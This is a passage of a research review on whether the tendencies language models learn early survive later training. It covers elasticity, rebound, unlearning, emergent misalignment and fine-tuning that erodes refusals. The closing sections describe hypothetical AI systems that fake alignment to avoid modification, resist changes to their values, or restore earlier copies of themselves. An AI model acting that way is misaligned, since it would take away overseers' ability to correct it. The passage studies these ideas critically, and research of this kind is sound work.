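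Sam and colleagues added the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Until then, the model trained only on ordinary text that had been rated safe. A fourth model, labelled 100%, trained only on such text throughout. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts a model complies with. They tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning (which teaches it to answer requests and included some safety training) and after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which can accidentally weaken refusals.

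The charts show the rates without printed values, so the clearest results are the rankings. Ordinary sampling picks each token from the model's ten most likely options. SafeBeam instead generates several possible continuations and drops those in which the model predicts the unsafe marker.

| Stage | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
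| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |

After pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. The paper is inconsistent about the mathematics stage, which matters most for persistence. The best point to introduce safety data is 20–60% according to the abstract, 0% or 20% according to the caption of the relevant chart, and roughly 20% according to the results section. Only 20% fits all three, so the paper gives little reason to think that the effects of safety data last through fine-tuning better when the data is introduced at 60% than when it is present from the beginning.

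Even so, the results count against a simple rule that earlier data has a stronger effect. The 0% model got safety data earlier than the 20% model, and got more of it. The two models' training differed only in the first 120 billion tokens, and both had the same kind of data for the remaining 480 billion. By that rule, the 0% model should have been safer at every stage, but under ordinary sampling it wasn't.

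This result could have other causes. The early safety data also contained descriptions of harmful things, so the 0% model learned more about them. The error bands reflect repeated sampling of answers, and the paper does not report repeating the pretraining runs, so differences between two schedules could partly be due to chance. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data might interfere with learning basic language skills if it comes too soon, but the 0% model had the highest average score on their own ability tests, 37.2%, against 35.6% for the 60% model.

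A simple classifier applied to the models' internal representations separated safe from unsafe passages best in models that had seen the safety data from the start, especially with the marker. SafeBeam relies on the association between the marker and unsafe text, which may be why it worked best with a 0% start. But models that started earlier also had more time with the marker, which could explain both results. Against prompts with specially optimised endings, models with 20% and 60% starts were safer under SafeBeam than those with a 0% start, and the start time made no clear difference under ordinary sampling.

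*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems throughout pretraining, in the last 9% or in the final 1%. The late additions changed the pretrained models' behaviour most. Recency can explain this, since little training followed to dilute the effect. It is less certain whether the effects of late additions survive post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which they lasted through reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason.

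*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites studies that found patterns of internal activity corresponding to character traits, which emerge early in training and persist through it. But ordinary text is full of characters with recognisable traits, so later pretraining keeps rewarding the model for representing them. The finding therefore doesn't show that early learning lasts without reinforcement.

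### Longer pretraining and fragile models

A related idea is that a model becomes harder to change the longer it trains, which can be tested by varying the length of pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on a test of reasoning. It was no better than a version that had stopped at 1.5 trillion tokens.

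The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because that model had much less training for its size. In the smaller model, the effect began after about 2,500 tokens per weight, while the larger one had reached only about 430. If this ratio determines when the effect begins, the larger model would need roughly 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

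The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models that had trained for longer. These models also lost more of their general ability to predict text when fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. Springer and colleagues call this *progressive sensitivity*.

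A two-layer linear network shows how it can arise. Suppose that the network has learned several modes completely, and that random noise of variance $\gamma^2$ is then added to every weight in two $d \times d$ matrices. The noise in each layer passes through the weights of the other, so larger weights amplify it. Learning a further mode of strength $S_n$ removes $S_n^2$ from the error but adds $2d\gamma^2 S_n$ through this amplification. The net change in loss is

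$$(2d\gamma^2 - S_n)\,S_n$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, learning a mode of strength 10 removes 100 units of error and adds 20 once the noise is applied. Learning a mode of strength 1 removes one unit and adds two, so a network that will later be exposed to this noise has lower error without that mode. Since networks learn strong modes first, longer training eventually reaches modes that add more error than they remove.

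This result partly supports the idea that broad tendencies resist removal. A strong mode loses a smaller share of its benefit to random disturbance than a weak one, which may help broad patterns survive fine-tuning on unrelated material. But longer training does not make existing modes more resistant to such disturbance.

Progressive sensitivity makes weights more fragile rather than harder to change. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning limits the damage but can prevent the model from learning the new task properly. With the learning rate tuned for each model, longer pretraining eventually harmed performance on two of the six new tasks tested with the 30-million-weight models, and harmed general text prediction in four. The result seems to conflict with reports of "elasticity", a tendency of fine-tuned models to return towards their pretrained behaviour, which the next section covers.

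Pretraining methods can change how much this fragility builds up. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay during pretraining produced models that did better after further training, even when it did not give the lowest pretraining loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues) reduced later forgetting with training methods that favour flatter regions of the loss, including a larger learning rate.

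## Attempts to change what pretraining put into a language model

Developers often use post-training to counter something a language model learned in pretraining, such as a tendency to write abuse when asked. If the behaviour stops, post-training may have removed whatever produced it, or it may have only suppressed the behaviour, in which case a little more training can bring it back.

### Elasticity

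Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they had after pretraining, which they call *elasticity*. It includes *resistance*, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour during fine-tuning, and *rebound*, the tendency of a more thoroughly fine-tuned model to return to that behaviour faster when later training opposes the fine-tuning.

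Their theory relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability $p$ to the next token, a suitable code can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Text that the model predicts well therefore needs few bits, and the average number of bits per token is the training loss in different units.

Ji and colleagues treat all of a model's training as the compression of one combined dataset. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data (examples of the behaviour that developers want), and $D_3$ a smaller set still, for later fine-tuning. If a continuation has probability $p_i$ in dataset $D_i$, its probability in the combined data is

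$$p = \frac{|D_1|\,p_1 + |D_2|\,p_2 + |D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1| + |D_2| + |D_3|}$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of each dataset. Their theorem states that if $D_1$ is $k$ times as large as $D_2$, adding a little of $D_3$ changes the model's fit to $D_2$ about $k$ times as fast as its fit to $D_1$. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer one, which stands for the larger dataset, stretches less.

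The theorem's result depends on the amount of pretraining data but not on its place in the training sequence. The formula has no term for order, so it predicts that a model trained on the alignment data first and the pretraining data afterwards would behave the same way.

It also leaves out the extra influence of recent data when training comes in stages. Suppose a polite refusal follows a certain kind of request 10% of the time in the pretraining data and 90% of the time in the alignment data, and there is a thousand times as much pretraining data. In the combined data, the refusal follows 10.08% of the time. If real training worked like this, alignment would have almost no effect in the first place.

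The theorem also has a problem with its sign. Ji and colleagues define their measure of fit as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value means shorter codes and a better fit, but they interpret a higher value as a worse fit. In the example above, if $D_3$ is unrelated to the other two datasets and contains the refusal half the time, adding it raises the refusal's probability slightly above 10.08%, which brings the model closer to the alignment data. The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments.

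### Training back and training forward

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models for one pass through a dataset and saved a copy after each third of it. They then collected each copy's answers to new prompts. Training "back" means training the third copy on the first copy's answers, and training "forward" means the reverse. These are the training losses:

| Fine-tuning data | Direction | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
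|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | Back | 0.1666 | 0.1835 | 0.2341 |
| | Forward | 0.2346 | 0.2345 | 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Back | 0.2011 | 0.1825 | 0.2393 |
| | Forward | 0.2542 | 0.2429 | 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | Back | 0.2845 | 0.2464 | 0.2277 |
| | Forward | 0.2883 | 0.2606 | 0.2709 |

Training back gave the lower loss in every case, including the comparisons between neighbouring copies. The gap here ranges from about 1% to 29%, but it was smaller for some neighbouring copies (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

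The consistency is impressive, but the loss on a set of answers combines how unpredictable the answers are with how far the model is from the one that wrote them. If the first copy's answers were more predictable, any model would have a lower loss on them. Scoring both sets of answers with an unrelated model would have shown how much of the gap comes from the difference in predictability.

Even if the gap is real, it may not be specific to pretraining, because none of the copies is the pretrained model. The third copy had passed through the first copy's state, but the first had never been in the third's. The test may therefore show only that a model returns to any recent state more easily than it reaches a new one, which would be a form of savings.

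### Rebound

To test the second effect, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of one behaviour, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of its opposite. In one task the models learned first to continue film reviews positively, then negatively, and in the other they learned first to give safe answers, then unsafe ones.

Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores than models trained on fewer, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The researchers' explanation is that a model far from its pretrained behaviour returns towards it quickly, then starts to resist further change as it gets close.

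The two-layer linear network described earlier shows the same steep fall followed by a slow one when new data contradict a learned mode, so this pattern does not require any memory of pretraining. But that network can't explain why the curves cross. Its behaviour depends on a single number, so a mode that starts out stronger always stays at least slightly stronger. The crossing is therefore the more distinctive finding, although the models with more positive training had also taken more steps, which may have made their weights more sensitive to each further step.

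Rebound also appeared when the negative examples came first and the positive ones second. The model quickly lost whichever behaviour it had learned in fine-tuning, so rebound is not specific to safe behaviour.

Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights and found stronger rebound in the larger ones. Rebound was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama trained on more text (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, with a similar trend between 0.1 and 1 trillion). This is evidence that the amount of pretraining affects rebound, although a longer-trained model differs from its earlier versions in other ways too. Pretraining came first in every run, so the experiments didn't test whether order matters.

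Constantinescu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about the effect of training order. When their models trained on equal amounts of two languages, learning a language first did not protect it from being forgotten.

Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes models more fragile. This can be consistent with elasticity, because they measured the loss of abilities from pretraining, while Ji and colleagues measured the loss of behaviour added afterwards. If longer pretraining makes every later update more disruptive, both kinds of loss should speed up. However, elasticity predicts that the model moves closer to its pretrained state, while fragility alone predicts that it moves away from both that state and the behaviour added later.

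### Which examples undo alignment

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured movement in this direction in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They asked which examples are responsible when fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. They hypothesized that examples with the largest gradients weaken refusals most, because there the aligned model's prediction differs most from the target.

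They took 15,000 harmless instructions with answers and fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 of them, chosen in one of three ways. They then measured the attack success rate and the KL divergence from both the pretrained and the aligned version of the model:

| Model | Examples chosen | Attack success rate | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
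| | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Middling gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| | Middling gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Before this fine-tuning, the attack success rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. Examples with large gradients did the most damage and left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But even in the worst case, the Llama model stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one.

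Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones. In parts of the last layer, large gradients pointed that way slightly more than medium-sized ones did (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41). They found no difference in the middle layers. They call this preliminary support and describe the relationship as complex.

Their description of the harmful examples suggests a simpler explanation. The examples were mostly questions with very short answers, such as classification tasks, whereas an aligned model tends to answer at length. Training on short answers pushes the model away from its conversational style, which the pretrained model never had. The model can therefore end up nearer to its pretrained version even if it has no tendency to return to it.

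### Training a skill away

Elasticity concerns behaviour that developers add. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) tried the opposite in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, training models to lose a skill. They used 21 tasks with two possible answers per question, most of them on Llama2-7B. They first fine-tuned the model on correct answers, then continued on the same questions with the answer chosen at random each time. They measured the result on new questions with the *forget ratio*:

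$$\frac{A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{forgot}}}{A_{\text{tuned}} - \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

Here $A_{\text{tuned}}$ is the model's accuracy after training on the correct answers, and $A_{\text{forgot}}$ is its accuracy after training on the random ones. A model that falls from 90% to 70% has a forget ratio of 0.5, and one that falls to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, has a ratio of 1.

The model learned to answer the training questions almost at random, but this did not always spread to new questions of the same kind. It usually spread for language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It spread much less for common sense and school science. These are the accuracies on new questions after training on random answers to 100 or 1,000 questions:

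| Task | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 84% | 86% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 66% | 50% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 71% | 69% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 77% | 50% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 71% | 50% |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 57% | 50% |

The scores of exactly 50 reflect the procedure, which stopped training once accuracy fell below that level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of examples makes little difference. This holds better for the most resistant tasks, such as ARC Easy and PIQA, than for BoolQ, QNLI and ARC Challenge, where the number determined whether forgetting was partial or complete.

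Training the model on random answers to one task often damaged its performance on another task more than on the original. After training on random answers to science questions, for instance, the model still answered other science questions well but began guessing on sentence-comparison tasks. The damage depended more on which task the researchers tested than on which task they had used for the forgetting. The results were similar when they trained on wrong answers instead of random ones, and when they used the older models GPT-J and GPT-2.

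Difficulty did not predict which skills would resist removal, but two other measurements weakly did. Skills tended to be harder to remove if the model had been more confident in its answers, and if its internal responses varied more from question to question. Zhang and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that "broader" tasks are harder to forget, though this is a narrower sense of breadth than usefulness across many tasks. A skill tested with varied questions may be harder to remove simply because forgetting how to answer some of them has little effect on the rest.

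They also found a weak but consistent tendency for the examples a model learned first to be the last it forgot. But they measured the learning order by retraining the model after it had forgotten the examples, so it does not show when the model first learned them in pretraining. As with the easy pictures that image classifiers seldom forget, both orders may reflect how well an example fits with everything else the model knows.

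Even where forgetting was complete, the model still contained the information it had stopped using. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to pick out correct answers from the model's internal responses, and it worked about as well after the forgetting as before.

### Old capabilities under a new surface

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves an old capability in place and adds a small transformation on top, which they call a *wrapper*. If the pretrained network computes $f(x)$, the fine-tuned one computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is the wrapper.

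For one task, they took a network that counted one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string contains three more *b*'s than *a*'s, for example, the network can get the right answer by counting *a*'s and adding three. A network that does this will give wrong answers on strings without that pattern, because it never learned to count *b*'s.

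The researchers tested for wrappers in several ways. Removing a few weights or units made the network count the original letter again. A linear classifier could still recover the old answer from the network's activations. Further training on a little of the original data restored the old skill within a few steps. The researchers report similar results for language models trained on simple children's stories.

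Jain and colleagues gave some of these networks their original skill without training, using Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. The compiled skills survived fine-tuning in the same way as trained ones, so their survival can't depend on the network having learned them early.

Two features of the design favour the survival of the old skill. The fine-tuning used a learning rate one to three orders of magnitude below that of pretraining, which limits how far it can change the lower layers. The new task could also use the old skill. In the letter-counting case, the new count builds on the old one, so removing the old count would make the new answers wrong. The result is good evidence that later learning can preserve the skills it builds on, but weaker evidence about skills that the new task neither uses nor rewards.

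*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports a similar result for language models that track which object is where in a story. The fine-tuned models solved the task in roughly the same way as the original models, and most of their improvement came from handling position information better.

### Where cognitive biases come from

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. In the framing effect, for example, a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias.

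One study took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each one separately on the instruction data that developers had used for OLMo-7B and on the data they had used for T5-11B. It repeated each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models that share instruction data should have similar biases if the biases come from that data, while models that share a starting point should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

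The pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data. The researchers used the silhouette score to measure how well each grouping fitted. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned gave the same ranking.

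The groups still overlap heavily at a score of 0.104. Random seeds also visibly affected individual biases. The average scores over three seeds correlated at only 0.49 with those of the original fine-tuned OLMo and 0.59 with those of the original fine-tuned T5. Pretraining had the larger influence of the two, but both influences were modest.

It is also doubtful that the biases *persisted*, because some of them were barely present before fine-tuning. The table gives scores for two biases. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias here means judging a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

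| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

Most of the models kept these directions after the researchers swapped the instruction data. Pretraining therefore seems to have determined how each model would respond to fine-tuning, without producing the finished behaviour. Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. In this report's terms, it is closer to path dependence than to persistence.

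The swap can't show which part of pretraining is responsible for the biases, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their data, and the experiment did not vary when either model was trained on any given data. Neither instruction dataset was designed to reduce these biases, and the main experiments used *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A longer training run that penalised the biases directly might have removed them.

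### Broad change from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior broadly, although the results so far make it look superficial. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave hostile or unethical answers in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how later work extended the result. Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports had the same effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Even the smallest possible LoRA addition was enough:

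$$W' = W + b\,a^{T}$$

Here $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, and $a$ and $b are single columns of numbers. The addition responds to one pattern in the layer's input and produces one pattern in its output. A broad tendency does not have to be learned early, since a short, late phase of training can evidently produce one with very little change to the model's weights.

Researchers disagree about where the new behaviour comes from. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes it to the erosion of earlier alignment, which would make it another case of rebound. If so, refusals should be among the first behaviours to disappear. But models with emergent misalignment can still refuse directly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to open-ended questions, so at least some of the alignment survives.

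Betley and colleagues suggested instead that the model takes on a malicious persona. Pretraining text contains many villains, so fine-tuning may only make the model more likely to use a pattern it already has. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal responses to test questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This gives some support to the idea that, as with the cognitive biases, what a model learned earlier influences the direction in which it changes.

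*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. Training on a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but most of that speed came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could still repeatedly switch models between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

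The size of the effect is also hard to compare across studies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. They also point out that the usual measurements depend on a small set of questions and the choice of judge, and can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

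### General and narrow solutions

A model trained on insecure code could learn only to write bad code, and it is not obvious why it should learn something broader. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues compared these two outcomes and argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow behaviour. To find ways of fine-tuning that avoided broad misalignment, they added a KL divergence term to the loss, which can penalise changes in the model's answers outside the fine-tuning task.

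This comparison separates the effect of a solution's breadth from the effect of learning it early. Models learn both solutions in the same late phase and from the same data, so if they favour the general one, it can't be because they learned it first.

A linear model with two weights shows how a general solution can be the more efficient one. Suppose that one weight responds to a feature present in every prompt, with strength $c$, and the other to a feature present only in prompts about code, with strength 1. Fine-tuning on code has to shift the output by $\delta$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature's strength, and other prompts then shift by

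$$\frac{c^2}{1 + c^2}\,\delta$$

With $c = 3$, 90% of the change spreads to prompts that have nothing to do with code. A narrow solution that changed only the second weight would fit the training data equally well, but the squared size of the change would be ten times as large and training would be ten times slower. A penalty on changes elsewhere can force the narrow solution, but it still requires the larger change and slower training.

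Evidence from real models is consistent with this. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run to look for other solutions. It found no run that left the model better aligned in general while matching or improving on the original training loss. The test covered only one fine-tuning task, and varying the schedule may not reach every solution, but the generally misaligned solution does not seem to depend on a particular schedule.

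*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compared four ways to stop fine-tuning on a narrow task from causing broader misalignment. One penalised divergence from a safe model's answers, another penalised changes in internal features, and a third added activity associated with an "evil" persona during training. The fourth mixed ordinary instruction data into the training and gave the best results overall. It was most effective when the researchers chose texts that an aligned model predicts much better than a misaligned one, which in effect kept rewarding the old behaviour where it differed most from the new.

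A solution that is easy to learn can also be easy to remove. In the two-weight model, training on ordinary prompts unrelated to code returns the shared weight to its original value, which removes the whole shift on those prompts and 90% of the shift on code. The same training would not undo a purely narrow change, because it never involves the code-specific weight. A broad change is therefore easier to undo with training on any kind of prompt. However, the two-weight model doesn't include later skills that depend on the shared weight, which might make the change harder to undo.

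No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given one language model two matched tendencies, either one learned early and one late or one broad and one narrow, and then trained against both equally to see which is harder to remove. The comparison of general and narrow solutions comes closest, but it measures how easily a model acquires each one. Emergent misalignment would be a convenient case for testing removal. Researchers could produce a broad and a narrow version that do equally well on the insecure code, train both on the same corrective data, and count the steps until each disappears.

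## The argument that broad tendencies learned first would be hardest to remove

The worry that broad tendencies learned first would be especially hard to remove comes from writing about the goals of future AI systems, and it depends on four premises:

1. Gradient descent learns broadly shared structure first.
2. Some behaviours that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or keeping options open, are structure of this kind.
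3. What a network learns first is hard to remove.
4. Later training will not push against these tendencies hard enough, or in enough situations, to remove them.

If all four premises hold, a capable agent could keep a drive to gain resources or avoid shutdown despite its developers' later efforts to remove it. No single author appears to have stated all four together, and some are mostly background assumptions.

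### Where the premises come from

The main support for the first premise is Saxe and colleagues' finding that deep linear networks learn strong patterns before weak ones. Broad patterns are usually but not always strong. Writers on AI goals seldom state this premise explicitly.

The second has a longer history. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2012 that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. This idea is known as *instrumental convergence*. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form. They defined the power of a state $s$ as its average value over many reward functions $R$:

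$$\text{power}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V_R(s)\right]$$

Here $V_R(s)$ is the reward an agent can expect from $s$ onwards. They proved that, in a wide class of environments, optimal agents with randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards states with high power. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among nine others. If all ten outcomes have independent random values, carrying on is better for 90% of reward functions.

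Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended this work to agents that learn their goals in training. They assumed that the agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards, and found that incentives to seek power are still likely under some simplifying assumptions.

These results concern what an agent with a goal would work out by planning. An agent that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, but only until it has delivered the coffee. It has no separate drive for survival that training could remove. The four-premise argument, by contrast, is about a tendency that training builds into the weights.

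In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) gives a hypothetical example of such a tendency. An AI trained to value diamonds also acquires a drive for power, because habits of that kind are useful across many training tasks. Ngo and colleagues suggest that training could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring resources, since many real-world tasks require them. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists goals of this type as one of several hypotheses, along with the goals that developers intended and the pursuit of reward.

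It is less clear that networks would learn these tendencies early. Resources bring an agent no reward until it knows how to use them, so it may learn to gather them only after it has learned more specific skills. Keeping options open also takes different actions in different tasks, such as holding cash when trading and avoiding dead ends in a maze. Until a network represents these as the same thing, it has several narrow patterns rather than one broad one. A language model probably learns the concept of gaining resources early in pretraining, but it can do so without developing a tendency to gain them.

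Ngo and colleagues cite a study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which larger language models gave more answers expressing a desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals. So did models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is part of post-training. These answers may not match how the models behave. And if post-training strengthens the tendency, the result is weak evidence that it was fixed early.

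The third premise is often implicit. Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, observes that discussions of models that fake good behaviour tend to assume that such a model appears early enough in training and then prevents further changes to its goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) suggests why this might happen. Many partly learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid such changes. This reason applies only to an agent that can anticipate the changes and act to avoid them, not to early learning in general.

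Ngo and colleagues support the fourth premise when they warn that penalising power-seeking could reward doing it discreetly or in situations that nobody monitors closely. Carlsmith is more divided, for reasons given below.

### High and low path dependence

Arguments about AI goals often depend on whether path dependence is high or low. If it is high, a feature that a network learns early can screen off a later one, which doesn't form because the early feature already serves the same function. If it is low, something that develops late may replace much of what the network learned earlier, perhaps because it handles more cases with fewer weights.

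In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) examines both high and low path dependence. He calls a model deceptively aligned if it performs well in training to avoid being modified, so that it can pursue a different goal later. With high path dependence, the outcome depends on which changes gradient descent makes along the way and how much each one improves performance. With low path dependence, similar training runs all end at roughly the same simple solution.

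As evidence for high path dependence, he notes that some copies of the language model BERT generalised very differently from others after fine-tuning on the same data, and that identical reinforcement learning setups can succeed in one run and fail in the next. As evidence against it, he cites grokking, where the long stage before the network generalises seems to make no difference to the final solution. He also cites work suggesting that gradient descent finds a given solution about as often as one would by drawing random weights and keeping those that perform well. He leans slightly towards low path dependence. The BERT and reinforcement learning results show that runs can diverge, but not that their earliest training had the most influence.

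In the high scenario, Hubinger starts from a model with *proxies*, goals that only roughly match the intended one. In a simple video game called CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to run to the right because the coin was always at that end of the level. He then describes three ways in which training could continue:

- Gradient descent improves the proxies until they match the intended goal, before the model understands that it is in training.
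- The model comes to understand what its developers want, and gradient descent replaces the proxies with a pointer to that understanding.
- Gradient descent turns the proxies into long-term goals. The model then behaves as its developers want so that it can pursue those goals later.

An early, inaccurate goal survives only in the last case. Hubinger says that the proxies then "crystallize", because the model performs equally well whether its ultimate goal is coins or stamps, so the training loss no longer drives gradient descent to change that goal. He notes that regularisation can still alter the weights. This resembles what happens to a mode in a linear network when later data never involve it, except that here the model's own strategy removes the error.

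Hubinger considers this the easiest of the three routes, because it makes full use of what the model already knows about its training. Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could take it, because gradient descent moves in small steps, and each slight extension of the model's time horizon would normally have to raise its reward. A model that cares about coins slightly further into the future may earn no extra reward if its horizon is still too short to make deception worthwhile.

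Even if Hubinger is right, his account doesn't make broad tendencies the hardest to remove. Deception would protect a narrow goal, such as collecting stamps, just as well as a broad one, such as gaining power. He also finds that simplicity favours deceptive models in the low path-dependence scenario, although their extra reasoning counts against them. His concern about deception therefore doesn't depend on early learning being hard to remove.

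### How an agent's early values can shape its later training

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, offers another reason to expect early values to last. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as "shards" that form through rewarding experiences and influence decisions when particular contexts activate them. If seeing a friend smile feels rewarding, for instance, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke.

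Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, applies the theory especially to agents with "path-dependent control over the reinforcement events they later steer into". Because the actions of such agents affect their later training data, their early values could become self-reinforcing. Turner's diamond story illustrates the process:

1. The agent receives a reward after approaching a diamond, and training strengthens whatever led it there, perhaps a simple rule such as "if a diamond is near, move towards it".
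2. The rule takes the agent to more diamonds, which bring more reward and strengthen the rule further.
3. The agent solves a maze with a diamond at the end. Training strengthens its interest in diamonds along with its maze-solving skill, so that interest becomes active in more kinds of situation.
4. Other concepts that could have guided the agent's choices get little chance to develop, because the diamond rule already earns the reward.
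5. Once the agent can predict how an experience would change its values, it avoids experiences that would make it care less about diamonds.
6. Eventually it may interfere with training directly, for example by restoring an earlier copy of itself if its values begin to change.

The first four steps require no foresight, only that the agent's habits affect what it tries. A simple case shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that an agent chooses between a familiar action and a better one, which earns one extra unit of reward and which it currently picks with probability $p$. If a single weight $\theta$ sets the odds between them, the average push towards the better action is

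$$p(1-p) \ \text{ in reinforcement learning,} \qquad 1-p \ \text{ in supervised learning,}$$

where supervised learning means showing the agent the better action every time. At $p = 0.01$, the supervised push is a hundred times as strong, because the reinforcement learner tries the better action only once in a hundred attempts. These are the times it takes to reach $p = 0.5$, calculated here for very small training steps:

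| Initial chance of the better action | Reinforcement learning | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 7.9 |

Making the better action ten times rarer delays the reinforcement learner roughly ten times as long, but hardly affects the supervised learner. A reinforcement learner that never tries the better action gets no correction at all. Developers can get around this by demonstrating the action or by starting the agent in situations where it has to choose differently.

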